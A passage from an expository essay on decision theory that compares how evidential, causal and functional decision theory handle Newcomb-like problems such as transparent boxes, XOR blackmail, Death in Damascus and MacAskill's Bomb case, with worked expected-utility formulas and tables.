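The threshold is about 1% because the predictor makes mistakes 1% of the time. If an agent was 99% sure that she would two-box and then sees a full box, it is equally likely that she was wrong about herself and that the predictor was wrong about her. If she was even surer, the predictor's mistake is the more likely explanation. She then expects that if she output two-boxing, the predictor would still be wrong and she would get $1,001,000.

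Her expectations about herself can therefore be self-fulfilling. If she expects to one-box on seeing a full box, she does so, and if she is confident enough that she will two-box, she two-boxes. Over many rounds with the same predictor, the first kind of agent averages $990,010 and the second $11,000, although both follow the same rule and describe the game correctly.

This is good evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares did not intend the FDT agent to condition first. They criticize EDT because an EDT agent's choices are "at the mercy of her priors", and they say CDT and FDT agents' choices are not. They also reach their totals for the transparent boxes without giving r a value. An agent who conditioned first would need a value for r, and she would get the same totals only if r were 50%, since α is then 0.99.

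### Two predictors with the same record

An agent who conditions first also needs to know what kind of mistakes the predictor makes. In the model above, a predictor who is wrong would have been wrong whichever output the agent produced, so she leaves box B empty for a one-boxer and fills it for a two-boxer.

A different predictor might read the agent perfectly 98% of the time, fill box B regardless of what the agent would do 1% of the time, and leave it empty regardless the remaining 1%. One-boxers again find a full box 99% of the time, and two-boxers 1%. An agent who doesn't condition and one who intervenes first both get the same figures as before.

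For the agent who conditions first, the figures change. She sees a full box, so either the predictor has read her correctly and expects her to one-box, which has prior probability 0.98r, or the predictor would have filled the box anyway, which has prior probability 0.01. If she had been read correctly, a two-boxing output would have left her with $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. If the box would have been full anyway, two-boxing gains her $1,000. She should one-box if

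0.98r × $999,000 > 0.01 × $1,000

This holds when r is above about 0.001% (1 in 98,000), a threshold roughly a thousand times lower than before. She can't work out which threshold applies from the predictor's success rate, because observed rates don't determine what would have happened in a particular case. For the same reason, they don't show whether Ted would have escaped cancer without asbestos.

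### A case in which conditioning first leads to a different choice

An FDT agent who understands her own theory will be almost certain that she one-boxes on seeing a full box, so r will be close to 1. She then takes one box whether or not she first conditions on what she sees, so observers could not tell from her choice with the transparent boxes which of the two rules she follows.

In the counterfactual mugging, Omega asks an agent for $100 after a coin lands tails, and would have paid her $10,000 on heads if she were willing to pay on tails. How the coin lands does not depend on the agent's output. If she first conditions on being asked for the money, she rules out heads, and intervening on her output does not make heads possible again. She therefore refuses, however confident she was that she would pay. She also refuses if she intervenes first and then conditions. She pays only if she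 does not condition, because her calculation then still includes the $10,000.

MacDermott and colleagues say that FDT one-boxes with transparent boxes because it does not condition on observations. This is correct for their definition of FDT, and it explains why updating in their sense leads to two-boxing. But an agent who updates can also one-box if she updates before she intervenes and then lets the contents of the box change. Counterfactual mugging is therefore the better test of whether an agent acts as she would have committed to act, because committing before the toss would have been worth $4,950 to her.

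### Other published definitions

Some supporters of FDT accept that it needs a better definition. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, an Alignment Forum post by a published decision theorist, grants that FDT may be underdefined but argues that one can build well-defined variants that achieve the theory's original goals. Several writers have restated the theory in their own notation, and they do not all treat the observation the same way.

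MacDermott and colleagues give the least ambiguous account. Their FDT agent intervenes on her decision rule and does not condition on anything. Their wording is a little less precise than their formula, because they introduce the formula as the expected utility of each "action" although it varies the rule. They also make a mistake about CDT. They say in one sentence that it one-boxes when the boxes are transparent, but it two-boxes according to their formula and their table of results.

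Their alternative, updateful FDT, both intervenes on the action and conditions on the observation. By Pearl's convention the agent intervenes first, which agrees with their verdict that she two-boxes. To get a suitable graph, they suggest reversing the arrow from the decision rule to the action, so that choosing an action changes the rule. With transparent boxes, this creates a loop from the action to the rule, to the prediction, to what the agent sees, and back to the action. Intervening on the action first breaks the loop by cutting the arrow from what she sees to her action. Conditioning first would require probabilities for the graph with the loop still in it, and their framework allows only graphs without loops.

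One can also define FDT without a graph. Each policy gets its own probability distribution over complete histories consistent with it, and the agent adopts the policy whose distribution has the best expected outcome. She again does not condition on her observation, because she compares the policies before she considers it. This version avoids part of Schwarz's complaint about acts that do not happen, because an agent whose policy is to two-box on seeing a full box still follows that policy when she finds the box empty. But whoever supplies the distributions would need to know what would happen if the agent's decision function were different.

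The formula in the later Damascus paper is harder to place. Soares and Levinstein define the expected utility of a as

U(a) = Σ P(s | do(fdt(P, G) = a)) · u(o[a, s])

In the formula, s is a state of the world and o[a, s] is the outcome of doing act a in that state. The paper lists the agent's observations among the inputs to her algorithm, but the formula does not condition on those observations. The paper calls P her credences (her degrees of confidence) but doesn't say whether she has updated them on what she has just seen.

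If P is her prior, the formula causes trouble in ordinary decisions. Recall the agent who hears a weather forecast before deciding whether to take an umbrella. Carrying it costs 1 and getting wet costs 10. It rains on 35% of all days, but on only 5% of days with a dry forecast. Today's forecast is dry. Because o[a, s] is the outcome of doing a in state s, the formula has her doing the same thing in every state, including those with a forecast of rain:

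Carrying the umbrella: −1

Leaving it at home: 0.35 × (−10) = −3.5

She carries the umbrella, as if she had not heard the forecast, whereas under equation (4) she leaves it at home. The later formula also has her leave it at home only if *a* stands for her output for today's forecast alone and the outcome in other states depends on her other outputs.

If P already includes the forecast, she compares −1 with −0.5 and correctly leaves the umbrella behind. But on that reading, the formula means she conditions first and intervenes second, so with transparent boxes her choice depends on r. The paper's worked example, about a blackmail letter, does not settle whether she conditions before intervening. Soares and Levinstein include states in which no letter arrives, so the agent does not condition on the letter after intervening. She could still have conditioned on it beforehand, since changing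 her output can change whether a letter comes.

William MacAskill's notation in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* has a similar gap. He writes P(S † A) for the probability that state S would occur if the algorithm the agent is running had output A "in this decision situation". The observation is part of that situation, but here it only identifies which output is meant. He uses the same letter P in his definitions of EDT and CDT, which also have no term for the observation. In those theories, P must already take into account what the agent has seen, or she would ignore it. If P means the same thing in his definition of FDT, the agent conditions on the observation before she evaluates the counterfactual.

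MacAskill's argument about avocado and hummus relies on a different reading, in which P is the agent's prior from before she tasted either sandwich, and she chooses avocado. This follows if she uses that prior and also does the same thing in every state, as the agent with the umbrella did. MacAskill had read a revised version of the Damascus paper and may have got the idea from its formula, although he says that his main target is the 2017 paper. He notes that his formal setup differs slightly from the one in that paper and doubts that this matters for his purposes. It does matter for the sandwiches, because the agent chooses hummus under equation (4). She would also choose hummus if she updated on the tasting before using the dagger.

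Kocurek bundles the agent's probabilities, options and utilities into a single "decision situation", which is the input to the agent's algorithm. To evaluate an option, the agent asks how likely each state would be if her algorithm ranked that option highest. The probabilities represent her current state of belief, so an observation changes both the input, as in equation (4), and the beliefs from which she starts. On this reading of the definition, she first conditions on the observation and then supposes that her algorithm has a different output.

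Kocurek nevertheless says without qualification that FDT recommends taking one box when both are transparent, because if the agent's algorithm had output two-boxing, the predictor would very likely have foreseen this and left box B empty. This inference is sound for an agent who expected to one-box. But suppose she had been 99.9% sure that she would take both boxes. When she sees the million, she should conclude that the predictor has probably made a mistake, and she can no longer assume that it would have foreseen a two-boxing output. In the model with a 1% error rate, she would put the chance that the predictor is right at only 9%, and take both boxes. Kocurek's verdict holds for her only if the formula uses the probabilities she had before she looked.

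## Blackmail letters and other warnings

Some warnings depend on the agent's output. For example, a predictor may send an alarming letter because of how she expects the agent to respond to it. Other bad news arrives whatever the agent would do.

### XOR blackmail

An agent has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but strictly honest predictor finds out whether the rumor is true. She also works out whether the agent would pay her $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. She sends the letter if and only if exactly one of these statements is true:

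- The house has no termites, and the agent will pay on receiving the letter.
- The house has termites, and the agent will not pay on receiving the letter.

The letter explains this rule. In logic, "XOR" means "exactly one of the two". Yudkowsky and Soares assume for simplicity that the predictor never makes a mistake.

Whether the letter comes depends both on the termites and on the agent's output for the letter. Suppose her prior probability of termites is 1%:

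| Output for the letter | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | No letter, −$1,000,000 | Letter, −$1,000 |
| Refuse | Letter, −$1,000,000 | No letter, $0 |

An FDT agent who receives the letter sets FDT(P, G, letter) and gives the columns their prior weights in both rows:

Paying: 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.99 × (−$1,000) = −$10,990

Refusing: 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.99 × $0 = −$10,000

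She refuses to pay. Her output determines which column the letter arrives in, but it doesn't change the prior probability of termites, so refusing is better whenever that probability is below 100%.

An EDT agent conditions on both the letter and her action. Given the letter, if she pays, she has no termites and loses only $1,000, but if she refuses, she has termites and loses $1,000,000. She therefore pays, because paying is evidence that she has no termites, even though it doesn't affect whether she has them. Over many such rumors, she loses an average of $10,990 per rumor, of which $990 goes to the predictor.

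A CDT agent also refuses to pay, but for a different reason than the FDT agent does. She updates on the letter, and if she knows she will refuse, she becomes certain she has termites. In her graph the termites are upstream of her action, so paying would only add $1,000 to a loss she already expects.

Yudkowsky and Soares show the difference by asking each agent what would have happened if she had paid. The CDT agent answers that she would still have received the letter and had termites, and would have lost another $1,000, which would mean that an infallible predictor had made a mistake. The FDT agent answers that she would have had termites but no letter. The CDT agent's answer doesn't harm her here because the termites don't depend on the prediction.

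An FDT agent who intervened and then conditioned on the letter would pay. She would keep only the two cells that contain a letter and compare −$1,000 with −$1,000,000, as the EDT agent does. Her graph would still show that paying has no effect on termites, but conditioning would bring back the correlation the intervention had removed. If she conditioned first and then intervened, she would use the same revised probability of termites in both rows and would refuse. If she had been certain from the start that she would refuse, she would instead be indifferent.

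The case goes back to *Exploiting EDT* (Fallenstein 2014) and, at greater length, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015). In their version, an artificial agent that plays the stock market assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and a researcher uses the same kind of message to ask for $100 million. An agent that follows EDT pays whenever the message comes, so its expected loss is $100.2 million, compared with $0.6 million for an agent that refuses.

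### Replies on behalf of EDT

The tickle defense doesn't help an EDT agent here. She has no cravings to learn from, and the letter links the termites directly to whether she pays. Yudkowsky and Soares note that she pays even if she knows herself perfectly. She refuses only if she gives paying a prior probability of zero and so never considers it.

Still, an EDT agent who hears about the scheme before any letter arrives, and expects that she would pay, will spend up to $990 to keep the letter from reaching her. Abram Demski similarly suggested, in a comment on Fallenstein's post, that the agent would send the researcher's emails straight to spam. The agent would also commit to refusing if she could. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that agents may commit to policies for future actions that they would not endorse without the commitment. This is consistent, and Schwarz separates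 binding from choosing in much the same way when he defends CDT. But an EDT agent who had no chance to prepare still pays.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *anthropic uncertainty in the evidential blackmail problem* argued that blackmail is essentially a violent attack, and that anyone can design attacks against the followers of any theory. However, the termite predictor gets money from anyone who would pay and nothing from anyone who would refuse, whichever theory they follow, so the problem is fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard.

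In *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, Treutlein (2017) questions what the agent learns from the letter. If the predictor predicts her behavior by simulating her, she can't tell whether she is the real agent or the simulated one. According to Treutlein, this makes her reasoning "more updateless".

Whether she refuses depends on how she handles this uncertainty. Suppose the predictor always simulates her reading the letter, with or without termites. If she learns only that she reads the letter at least once, she learns nothing about the termites, because she was certain to read it either way. The probability of termites stays at 1% whether she conditions on paying or on refusing, so she refuses.

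She might instead treat each reading, real or simulated, as an equally likely position for her to be in. An agent who pays reads the letter twice if the house has no termites and once if it has them, and the reverse is true for an agent who refuses. The probability of termites is then about 0.5% given that she pays and 2% given that she refuses. Her expected loss is about $6,000 if she pays and $19,800 if she refuses, so she pays. Treutlein's reply also requires a predictor who simulates the agent in enough detail to leave her unsure whether she is the simulation, because a predictor who only reasons about her doesn't create a second reader.

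A similar dispute affects a newer argument against EDT. David Lewis accused EDT of "an irrational policy of managing the news", using Newcomb's problem as his example. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with the charge but think Newcomb's problem is a poor example, because an FDT agent also takes one box and does not manage the news. On their account, she gives the same probability to everything upstream of her decision procedure whichever output she considers. This is true of an agent who uses equation (4), but not of one who sets her output and then conditions on the termite letter.

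Isaacs and Levinstein's own example has no predictor. Kidnappers toss a coin. They will free John if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, he sees a light that indicates heads (green) or tails (red) with 90% accuracy. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later light is also red. The kidnappers erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red. He now sees a red light.

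If John doesn't pay, his probability of torture is 90%. If he pays, the second light is rigged to be red, so the lights are either both red, or green and then red. The probability is still 90% after two reds, but 50% after green and red. He doesn't know which round he is in, so his overall probability is between 50% and 90%. An EDT agent who cares enough about torture therefore pays $1 to make the red light less informative. CDT and FDT agents don't pay, since nothing they do affects the coin.

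Isaacs and Levinstein think that XOR blackmail also supports Lewis's charge, but that John's case supports it more strongly because John predicts only himself and tampers with the signal directly. They concede that their reasoning fails if John may use only the information that he sees red at least once, because the probability of torture is then the same whether or not he pays. Treutlein's simulated agent refuses under this same assumption. Oddly, the assumption also implies that John would learn nothing from the colors if the kidnappers replaced each green flash with green, green, red and each red flash with green, red, red, since he would then be certain to see both.

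Defenders of EDT have two further replies to John's case. Arif Ahmed, an evidential theorist, thinks the comparison with an ostrich fits only a theory that recommends manipulating one's beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine. EDT does not recommend that. The second reply is that EDT could require the agent to choose only an act that she would still prefer once she was sure of choosing it. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that this requirement would plausibly change the verdict about John but object that it sometimes rules out every option. Yudkowsky and Soares add that it would not stop an EDT agent from paying the termite predictor.

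### Mechanical blackmail

In XOR blackmail, the agent's output affects the letter but not the damage. In another case from Yudkowsky and Soares, the output affects both. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and the agent $1,000,000 each if it became public. She has written a program that will publish the information, and once the program is running, only a $1,000 payment from the agent within 24 hours can stop it. She doesn't want to ruin herself, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. The program then notifies the agent by letter.

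EDT and CDT agents condition on receiving the letter. Since the program is already running, they compare losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000, and they pay. The blackmailer can foresee this and so can safely blackmail them.

An FDT agent sets her output for the letter. If it is "pay", the blackmailer starts the program. If it is "refuse", she starts it only by mistake. Let e be the probability of this mistake:

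Paying: −$1,000

Refusing: e × (−$1,000,000)

The agent refuses if the error rate e is below 0.1%. At 0.09%, refusing costs her $900 on average, so she refuses even when she is holding the letter and knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her. Yudkowsky and Soares then say that she pays if the error rate is 0.011%, but at that rate refusing costs only $110 on average, so by their own formula she would refuse. They probably meant 0.11%, at which refusing costs $1,100 on average and she pays.

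The threshold is the sum demanded divided by the loss threatened. In an earlier version by Soares and Fallenstein, a researcher demands $100 million from an artificial agent and threatens to release a computer virus that would cost it $150 million. The agent should refuse unless the researcher would wrongly attack a refuser more than two thirds of the time.

If the FDT agent intervened and then conditioned on the letter, she would pay whenever e was above zero, for the same reason as the CDT agent. If e were zero, no scenario in which she refused would include a letter, so the value of refusing would be undefined.

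Conditioning first gives an unstable answer. Let r be the agent's prior probability that she pays on receiving the letter. A letter can come in two ways. The blackmailer may be making the kind of mistake that leads her to start the program whatever the agent would do, or she may have correctly foreseen that the agent would pay. Given the letter, the probability of a mistake is

β = e / (r + (1 − r) × e)

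The agent now intervenes on her output. If the blackmailer is making a mistake, refusing costs $1,000,000. If not, refusing would have prevented the letter and costs nothing. With e at 0.09%, the results are:

| Prior probability of paying, r | Probability of a mistake, β | Value of paying | Value of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.09% | −$1,000 | −$900 | Refuse |
| 50% | 0.18% | −$1,000 | −$1,798 | Pay |
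| 1% | 8.3% | −$1,000 | −$82,637 | Pay |
| 0% | 100% | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | Pay |

She refuses if r is above about 90% and pays if it is lower. An agent who was sure she would pay concludes that the blackmailer read her correctly and that she would not have received the letter if her output had been different, so she refuses. An agent who was sure she would refuse concludes that the letter is a mistake and that refusing now would ruin her, so she pays. Each does the opposite of what she expected, whereas with the transparent boxes the same rule made the agent's expectations self-fulfilling.

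Leaving out the observation is not enough to resist every threat of this kind. Soares and Fallenstein describe a "retro blackmail" in which the researcher makes his prediction from a copy of the agent's original source code, and the agent can modify itself after he obtains the copy but before he decides whether to attack. An updateless version of CDT refuses to pay in the ordinary virus case but pays in the retro case, because nothing the agent does now can causally affect the copy's behavior. A CDT agent that was certain its copy would remain willing to pay would spend $49 million to avoid a modification that made it refuse. An FDT agent refuses to pay because it treats its own choice and the copy's as outputs of the same function.

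### Refusing a threat that has already arrived

Schwarz calls FDT's advice about blackmail insane. He imagines someone who can escape ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. FDT recommends refusing because people who would refuse seldom receive such threats. Schwarz answers that this threat has already arrived, so "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He stipulates that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, which means an FDT agent could end up in this position. The victim is also certain that nothing similar will ever happen again, so refusing can't deter anyone.

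An FDT agent would pay in many cases that fit this description. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, she refuses to pay $1 only if the blackmailer would wrongly threaten a refuser less than one time in a million. If the error rate were one in a thousand, refusing would cost $1,000 on average, so she would pay. Schwarz can restore his example by making the blackmailer more reliable. At one error in ten million, an FDT agent who receives the threat accepts ruin to save $1. The Bomb case, in which a predictor leaves a note, similarly puts the agent's life at stake.

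A reader replied to Schwarz that if the predictor is imperfect, the situations where FDT does worse are less likely than those where it does better. Schwarz largely agrees, but he prefers to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. He admits he can't prove this is the right test, just as neither side can settle the blackmail case from neutral premises.

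The two tests can give very different results, as with the mechanical blackmailer that has a 0.09% error rate. Among a million FDT agents, 900 lose $1,000,000 each, a total of $900 million. A million CDT agents lose $1,000 each, a total of $1 billion. FDT agents do slightly better as a group, but each of the 900 would have saved $999,000 by paying.

Schwarz's test must also hold more fixed than the letter's arrival. In XOR blackmail, the recipients who refuse to pay all have termites, and those who pay have none, so comparing all recipients would favor paying by $999,000. To get CDT's answer, that refusing is better by $1,000, the test has to compare agents whose houses are in the same condition. A causal theorist has good reason to hold the termites fixed, since neither agent can affect them. In mechanical blackmail, though, a defender of FDT would say that the running program should not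 be held fixed, because it depends on the agent's output.

A LessWrong user called dxu tried to explain why the alternative that didn't happen matters. In dxu's account, the victim might be the real person or a hypothetical one the blackmailer is considering, and the decision whether to pay determines which. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. Soares and Fallenstein make a weaker claim that avoids this objection. Their updateless agent acts as if it can't tell whether it is seeing a real attack or is part of the blackmailer's prediction, though it need not actually be in doubt.

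As with the hitchhiker, Schwarz can explain the appeal of refusing blackmail in terms of what the agent cares about. Someone proud enough to prefer mutual ruin to giving in would refuse under CDT, and blackmailers would tend to leave him alone. This may explain why evolution has given people a vengeful streak.

### Death in Damascus

In a story that Gibbard and Harper made popular among decision theorists, a man meets Death in Damascus, who says he is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, and Death finds him there, as he had planned. Yudkowsky and Soares turn the story into a decision problem. Death goes to the city listed in his appointment book, which he chose by perfectly predicting where the agent would be. The agent values survival at $1,000,000, and fleeing costs $1,000.

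Death gives the warning whether the agent would stay or flee, so conditioning on it removes the same scenarios for both options. An FDT agent therefore makes the same choice under all three rules. The theories differ in how they treat the appointment book, whose entry the agent has not seen.

When an FDT agent sets her output to fleeing, Death's appointment book lists Aleppo, and when she sets it to staying, the book lists Damascus. She dies either way, so she compares −$1,000 for fleeing with $0 for staying, and stays. An EDT agent also stays, because Death will be wherever she goes.

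A CDT agent treats the entry as fixed but doesn't know what it is. Since Death is a perfect predictor, her probability s that she will stay is also her probability that he will be in Damascus:

Staying: (1 − s) × $1,000,000

Fleeing: s × $1,000,000 − $1,000

If she is 90% sure that she will stay, staying is worth $100,000 to her and fleeing is worth $899,000. This makes her more likely to flee, but then Death is more likely to be in Aleppo, which makes fleeing less attractive. Soares and Levinstein follow a proposal by James Joyce, in which she keeps revising s, her probability of staying, until the two options have equal value at s = 50.05%.

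Causal theorists disagree about what she should do next. Joyce says she may take either option. Frank Arntzenius thinks CDT tells her only what to believe at this point. Soares and Levinstein assume she tosses a mental coin with these odds and that Death can predict how it lands. She then always dies, and because she flees 49.95% of the time, she also loses about $500 on average.

Yudkowsky and Soares add an offer that makes the disagreement more costly. For $1, the agent can buy a truly random coin, whose outcome Death cannot predict. If she lets the coin decide where she goes, she has a 50% chance of survival. Under FDT, buying it is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499,499, compared with $0 for staying. A CDT agent at her point of balance already values each option at $499,500, so she declines. She believes Death will find her wherever she goes, but she evaluates her options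 as if she had about an even chance of escape.

Gibbard and Harper accept the instability. On their view, any reason the man has to think he will go to Aleppo is a reason to think he would live longer in Damascus. Schwarz says most causal theorists would deny that CDT goes wrong in such cases. But the random coin gives them more to explain than the original story does, because a CDT agent won't pay a dollar for the coin even though it offers a real chance of survival.

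### The cosmic ray problem

A warning can also be about the agent herself. In Yudkowsky and Soares's cosmic ray problem, she may take either $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray strikes her brain and makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done. If she learns that this has happened, she must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. Someone tells her that, statistically, she takes the $100 only when a ray has struck her.

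If an EDT agent believes the warning, she evaluates taking the $100 by conditioning on that action, which leads her to conclude that a ray has struck her and that she will lose $900 overall. She therefore takes the $1, and the warning stays true. Soares and Fallenstein note that such an agent would associate the better action with damage to herself, and would pay a significant sum to be reset if she took it.

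CDT and FDT agents dismiss the warning. Their choice doesn't affect whether a ray strikes, so the expected hospital bill is essentially the same for both options, and they take the $100. This also shows that the warning was false. An FDT agent would take the $100 even if she conditioned on the warning, because the informant is reporting a statistical pattern and not responding to a prediction of her present choice. An infallible informant who understood her reasoning could not have given the warning.

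The problem arises only for an EDT agent who is already almost certain that she will take the $1. If a ray strikes one time in a million, she takes the $1 only if her prior probability of intending to take the $100 is below about nine in a million. Above that, her having wanted the $100 better explains her taking it. An evidential theorist can reasonably say that someone who prefers $100 to $1 should never have been so sure of taking the $1. Yudkowsky and Soares object that nothing in EDT corrects her once she is that sure.

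They use the cosmic ray problem to strengthen their point that an EDT agent ignores any action to which she gives probability zero. Schwarz rejects that point because many theorists allow probabilities conditional on events with probability zero. His objection doesn't apply to the cosmic ray problem, because both actions there have a positive probability.

### The verdicts compared

The mechanical blackmailer in this table has an error rate above zero but below one in a thousand. The last column gives the choice of an FDT agent who intervenes and then conditions on the message.

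| Case | Does her output affect the message? | EDT | CDT | FDT | FDT with conditioning afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR blackmail | Yes | Pay | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| Mechanical blackmail | Yes | Pay | Pay | Refuse | Pay |
| Death in Damascus | No | Stay | Unstable | Stay | Stay |
| Cosmic ray | No | Take $1 if she believes the warning | Take $100 | Take $100 | Take $100 |

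## The Bomb case and the dispute over disregarding what one sees

An FDT agent who faces a mechanical blackmailer may accept ruin to save a small sum. MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* introduces a starker case, called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb that will slowly burn her to death if she takes that box. Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to predict her choice. The predictor put a bomb in Left if the simulated agent took Right, and put nothing there if it took Left. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) cases, and left a note saying that she predicted Right and therefore put a bomb in Left.

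The agent is the last person in the universe. She has a happy life, and she knows that she will never meet anyone else or face another choice that a predictor has foreseen. So she has no reputation to protect and nobody to deter.

EDT and CDT agents condition on the bomb, compare losing $100 with burning to death, and take Right. An FDT agent sets her output for seeing the bomb. Suppose for now that the simulated agent saw the same bomb and the same note, so that this output determines the prediction:

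| Output on seeing the bomb | Predictor right | Predictor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Left | No bomb, $0 | Bomb, death |
| Right | Bomb, −$100 | No bomb, $0 |

If there is no bomb, she takes Left for free, whatever she would choose if she saw one. Let D be the sum of money whose loss would be as bad for her as burning to death.

Taking Left: 10⁻²⁴ × (−D)

Taking Right: (1 − 10⁻²⁴) × (−$100), or almost exactly −$100

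Left is better unless D is more than about $10²⁶. Yudkowsky and Soares treat death in the desert as equivalent to losing $1,000,000. At that figure, the bomb's expected cost to the agent is a billionth of a billionth of a dollar, so she takes Left even though she can see the bomb. MacAskill considers this recommendation much less plausible than the worst advice that EDT or CDT gives.

An agent who thought death infinitely bad would take Right under FDT as well, but she would also have to pay $100 to avoid any risk of death, however small. One of MacAskill's readers suspected that the extreme stakes distort people's judgment, and thought most people would refuse to press a button that paid them $100 but carried a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death. The reader suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. An FDT agent then takes Left if the predictor's error rate is below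 1 in 11. At an error rate of 1%, Left costs her $10 on average and Right costs $99. The objection still applies, since an agent who can see the fine loses $900 more by taking Left than by taking Right, but her choice seems less unreasonable.

### What the simulated agent sees

Wei Dai pointed out in a comment on MacAskill's post that the case does not specify what the simulated agent sees. Suppose it sees no bomb. It then takes Left, and the predictor leaves Left empty unless she makes a mistake. The real agent's output for seeing a bomb has no effect on the prediction, because nobody simulated her seeing one. Whichever output she sets, she sees a bomb with probability 10⁻²⁴, and the other scenarios are unaffected:

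Taking Left: 10⁻²⁴ × (−D)

Taking Right: 10⁻²⁴ × (−$100)

As in the umbrella decision, judging by the prior gives the same answer as updating. The FDT agent takes Right. She takes Left only if the simulated agent sees the bomb too.

She may not know which version she is in. Let w be her prior probability that the simulated agent sees the bomb. Taking Left is better if w × $100 exceeds about 10⁻²⁴ × D. If D is $1,000,000, w only has to exceed about 1 in 10²⁰. So under Dai's distinction, she avoids the bomb only if she was almost perfectly certain that the simulated agent would see an empty box.

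Doubts about the rest of the story matter more. Let h be her prior probability that somebody would put a bomb in Left whatever she was disposed to do. Taking Left then costs her about h × D, while taking Right still costs about $100. If D is $1,000,000, she takes Right when h is above 1 in 10,000. A commenter on Heighn's *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021), a reply to MacAskill, would take Right because no evidence could establish an error rate of one in a trillion trillion. An FDT agent with ordinary doubts would do the same. MacAskill's objection therefore concerns an agent who is far more certain about the predictor than anyone could reasonably be, though a philosopher may stipulate that certainty.

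The note creates another difficulty. An agent might plan to defy any note she finds, taking Left if it says "Right" and Right if it says "Left". Her choice would then make any such note false. A reader of *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) observed that even a nearly infallible predictor could hardly ever leave her a truthful note.

The decision theorist who proposed a "pragmatic" FDT in July 2026 describes a version that avoids the problem. The predictor shows the simulated agent a bomb and a note saying "Right". She leaves both for the real agent if the simulated agent takes Right, and neither if it takes Left. The table above applies to this version, and the FDT agent takes Left.

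Some readers propose a compromise: take Left unless there is a bomb in it. This is the same policy as the output "Right" in the table. A predictor who simulates the agent seeing a bomb would predict that the agent takes Right, and would nearly always put a bomb in Left, so the agent would nearly always pay $100. The compromise works only if the predictor simulates the agent seeing an empty box.

### Updating on the bomb before intervening

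An agent who intervenes first and then conditions on the bomb keeps only the two cells of the table that contain one, so she takes Right. If she conditions first and then intervenes, her choice depends on what she expected to do. Let r be her prior probability of taking Right on seeing the bomb. There are two ways she could come to see it. Either she would take Right and the predictor foresaw this, or she would take Left and the predictor made a mistake. Given the bomb, the probability of a mistake is

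γ = (1 − r) × 10⁻²⁴ / [(1 − r) × 10⁻²⁴ + r × (1 − 10⁻²⁴)]

She uses this probability for both outputs:

Taking Left: γ × (−D)

Taking Right: (1 − γ) × (−$100)

If she was sure she would take Right, γ is 0 and she takes Left. If she was sure she would take Left, γ is 1 and she takes Right. In both cases she does the opposite of what she expected, for the same reason as with the mechanical blackmailer.

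With D at $1,000,000, she takes Right only if r is below about 1 in 10²⁰, which means she was almost certain beforehand that she would take Left. In the version with a $1,000 fine and a 1% error rate, she takes Right if r is below about 9%.

### Guaranteed Payoffs

MacAskill bases his objection on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain what state the world is in and how much utility each action would give her should take the action that gives her the most. He thinks every plausible decision theory must satisfy it. The agent in Bomb can see what each box would do to her, so by this principle she should take Right.

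One might object that nobody should be completely certain of any fact about the world. MacAskill replies that an agent is certain of everything in her evidence, and that he could state a similar principle for near certainty.

Applied to earlier cases, the principle implies that an agent who sees two full boxes should take both, that one whom Omega asks for $100 should keep it, and that a hitchhiker who has reached the city should refuse to pay the driver. Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, used the hitchhiker case to argue that the principle is unsound. Another of MacAskill's readers gave an everyday example. If someone refuses to answer questions only when she is guilty, her silence reveals her guilt. To prevent this, she must sometimes refuse when she is innocent, although denying the crime would serve her better on that occasion.

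Vaniver, a MIRI employee who had edited the Damascus paper, described a bet in which an agent calls a coin toss, winning $2 if she is right and owing $1 if she is wrong. The other party is a good predictor who pays her winnings only if he predicts that she would have paid had she lost. Once she has lost, Guaranteed Payoffs implies that she should keep her dollar. Agents who pay when they lose average about $0.50, compared with nothing for those who refuse.

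These cases challenge anyone who accepts the principle but would pay the driver. Said Achmiz, who criticized FDT at length in the comments on Heighn's post, wrote that he would pay the driver but would not take Left. His reason was that the driver has saved his life for much less than it is worth to him, whereas by taking Left he would give up his life for nothing.

The two cases differ in whether the agent's plan has worked. An agent who pays the driver is in the city because the driver foresaw that she would pay, whereas an agent who takes Left sees a bomb only because the predictor failed. Someone might reasonably stick to plans that have worked and abandon those that have failed. But the predictor would foresee this too and leave the bomb, so an agent who intends to take Right if a bomb appears cannot get the benefit of being someone who takes Left.

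*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), by a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, adds a case in which the plan has worked and following it still seems absurd. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor simulates the agent to find out whether, thirty years after waking, she would painfully cut off her leg for no benefit. The prediction is 99.9% accurate, and the predictor wakes her only if he predicts that she would. Let W be the value of waking and L the cost of losing the leg:

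Cutting off the leg: 0.999 × (W − L)

Keeping it: 0.001 × W

An FDT agent cuts off her leg if L is less than about 99.9% of W. This case has the same structure as the hitchhiker case, with waking in place of rescue and the leg in place of $1,000. But the predictor gains nothing from the leg, so the agent cannot explain her choice by gratitude or fairness. Someone who would pay the driver but keep her leg probably pays for moral reasons, not because of FDT.

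### Judging a plan by the prior

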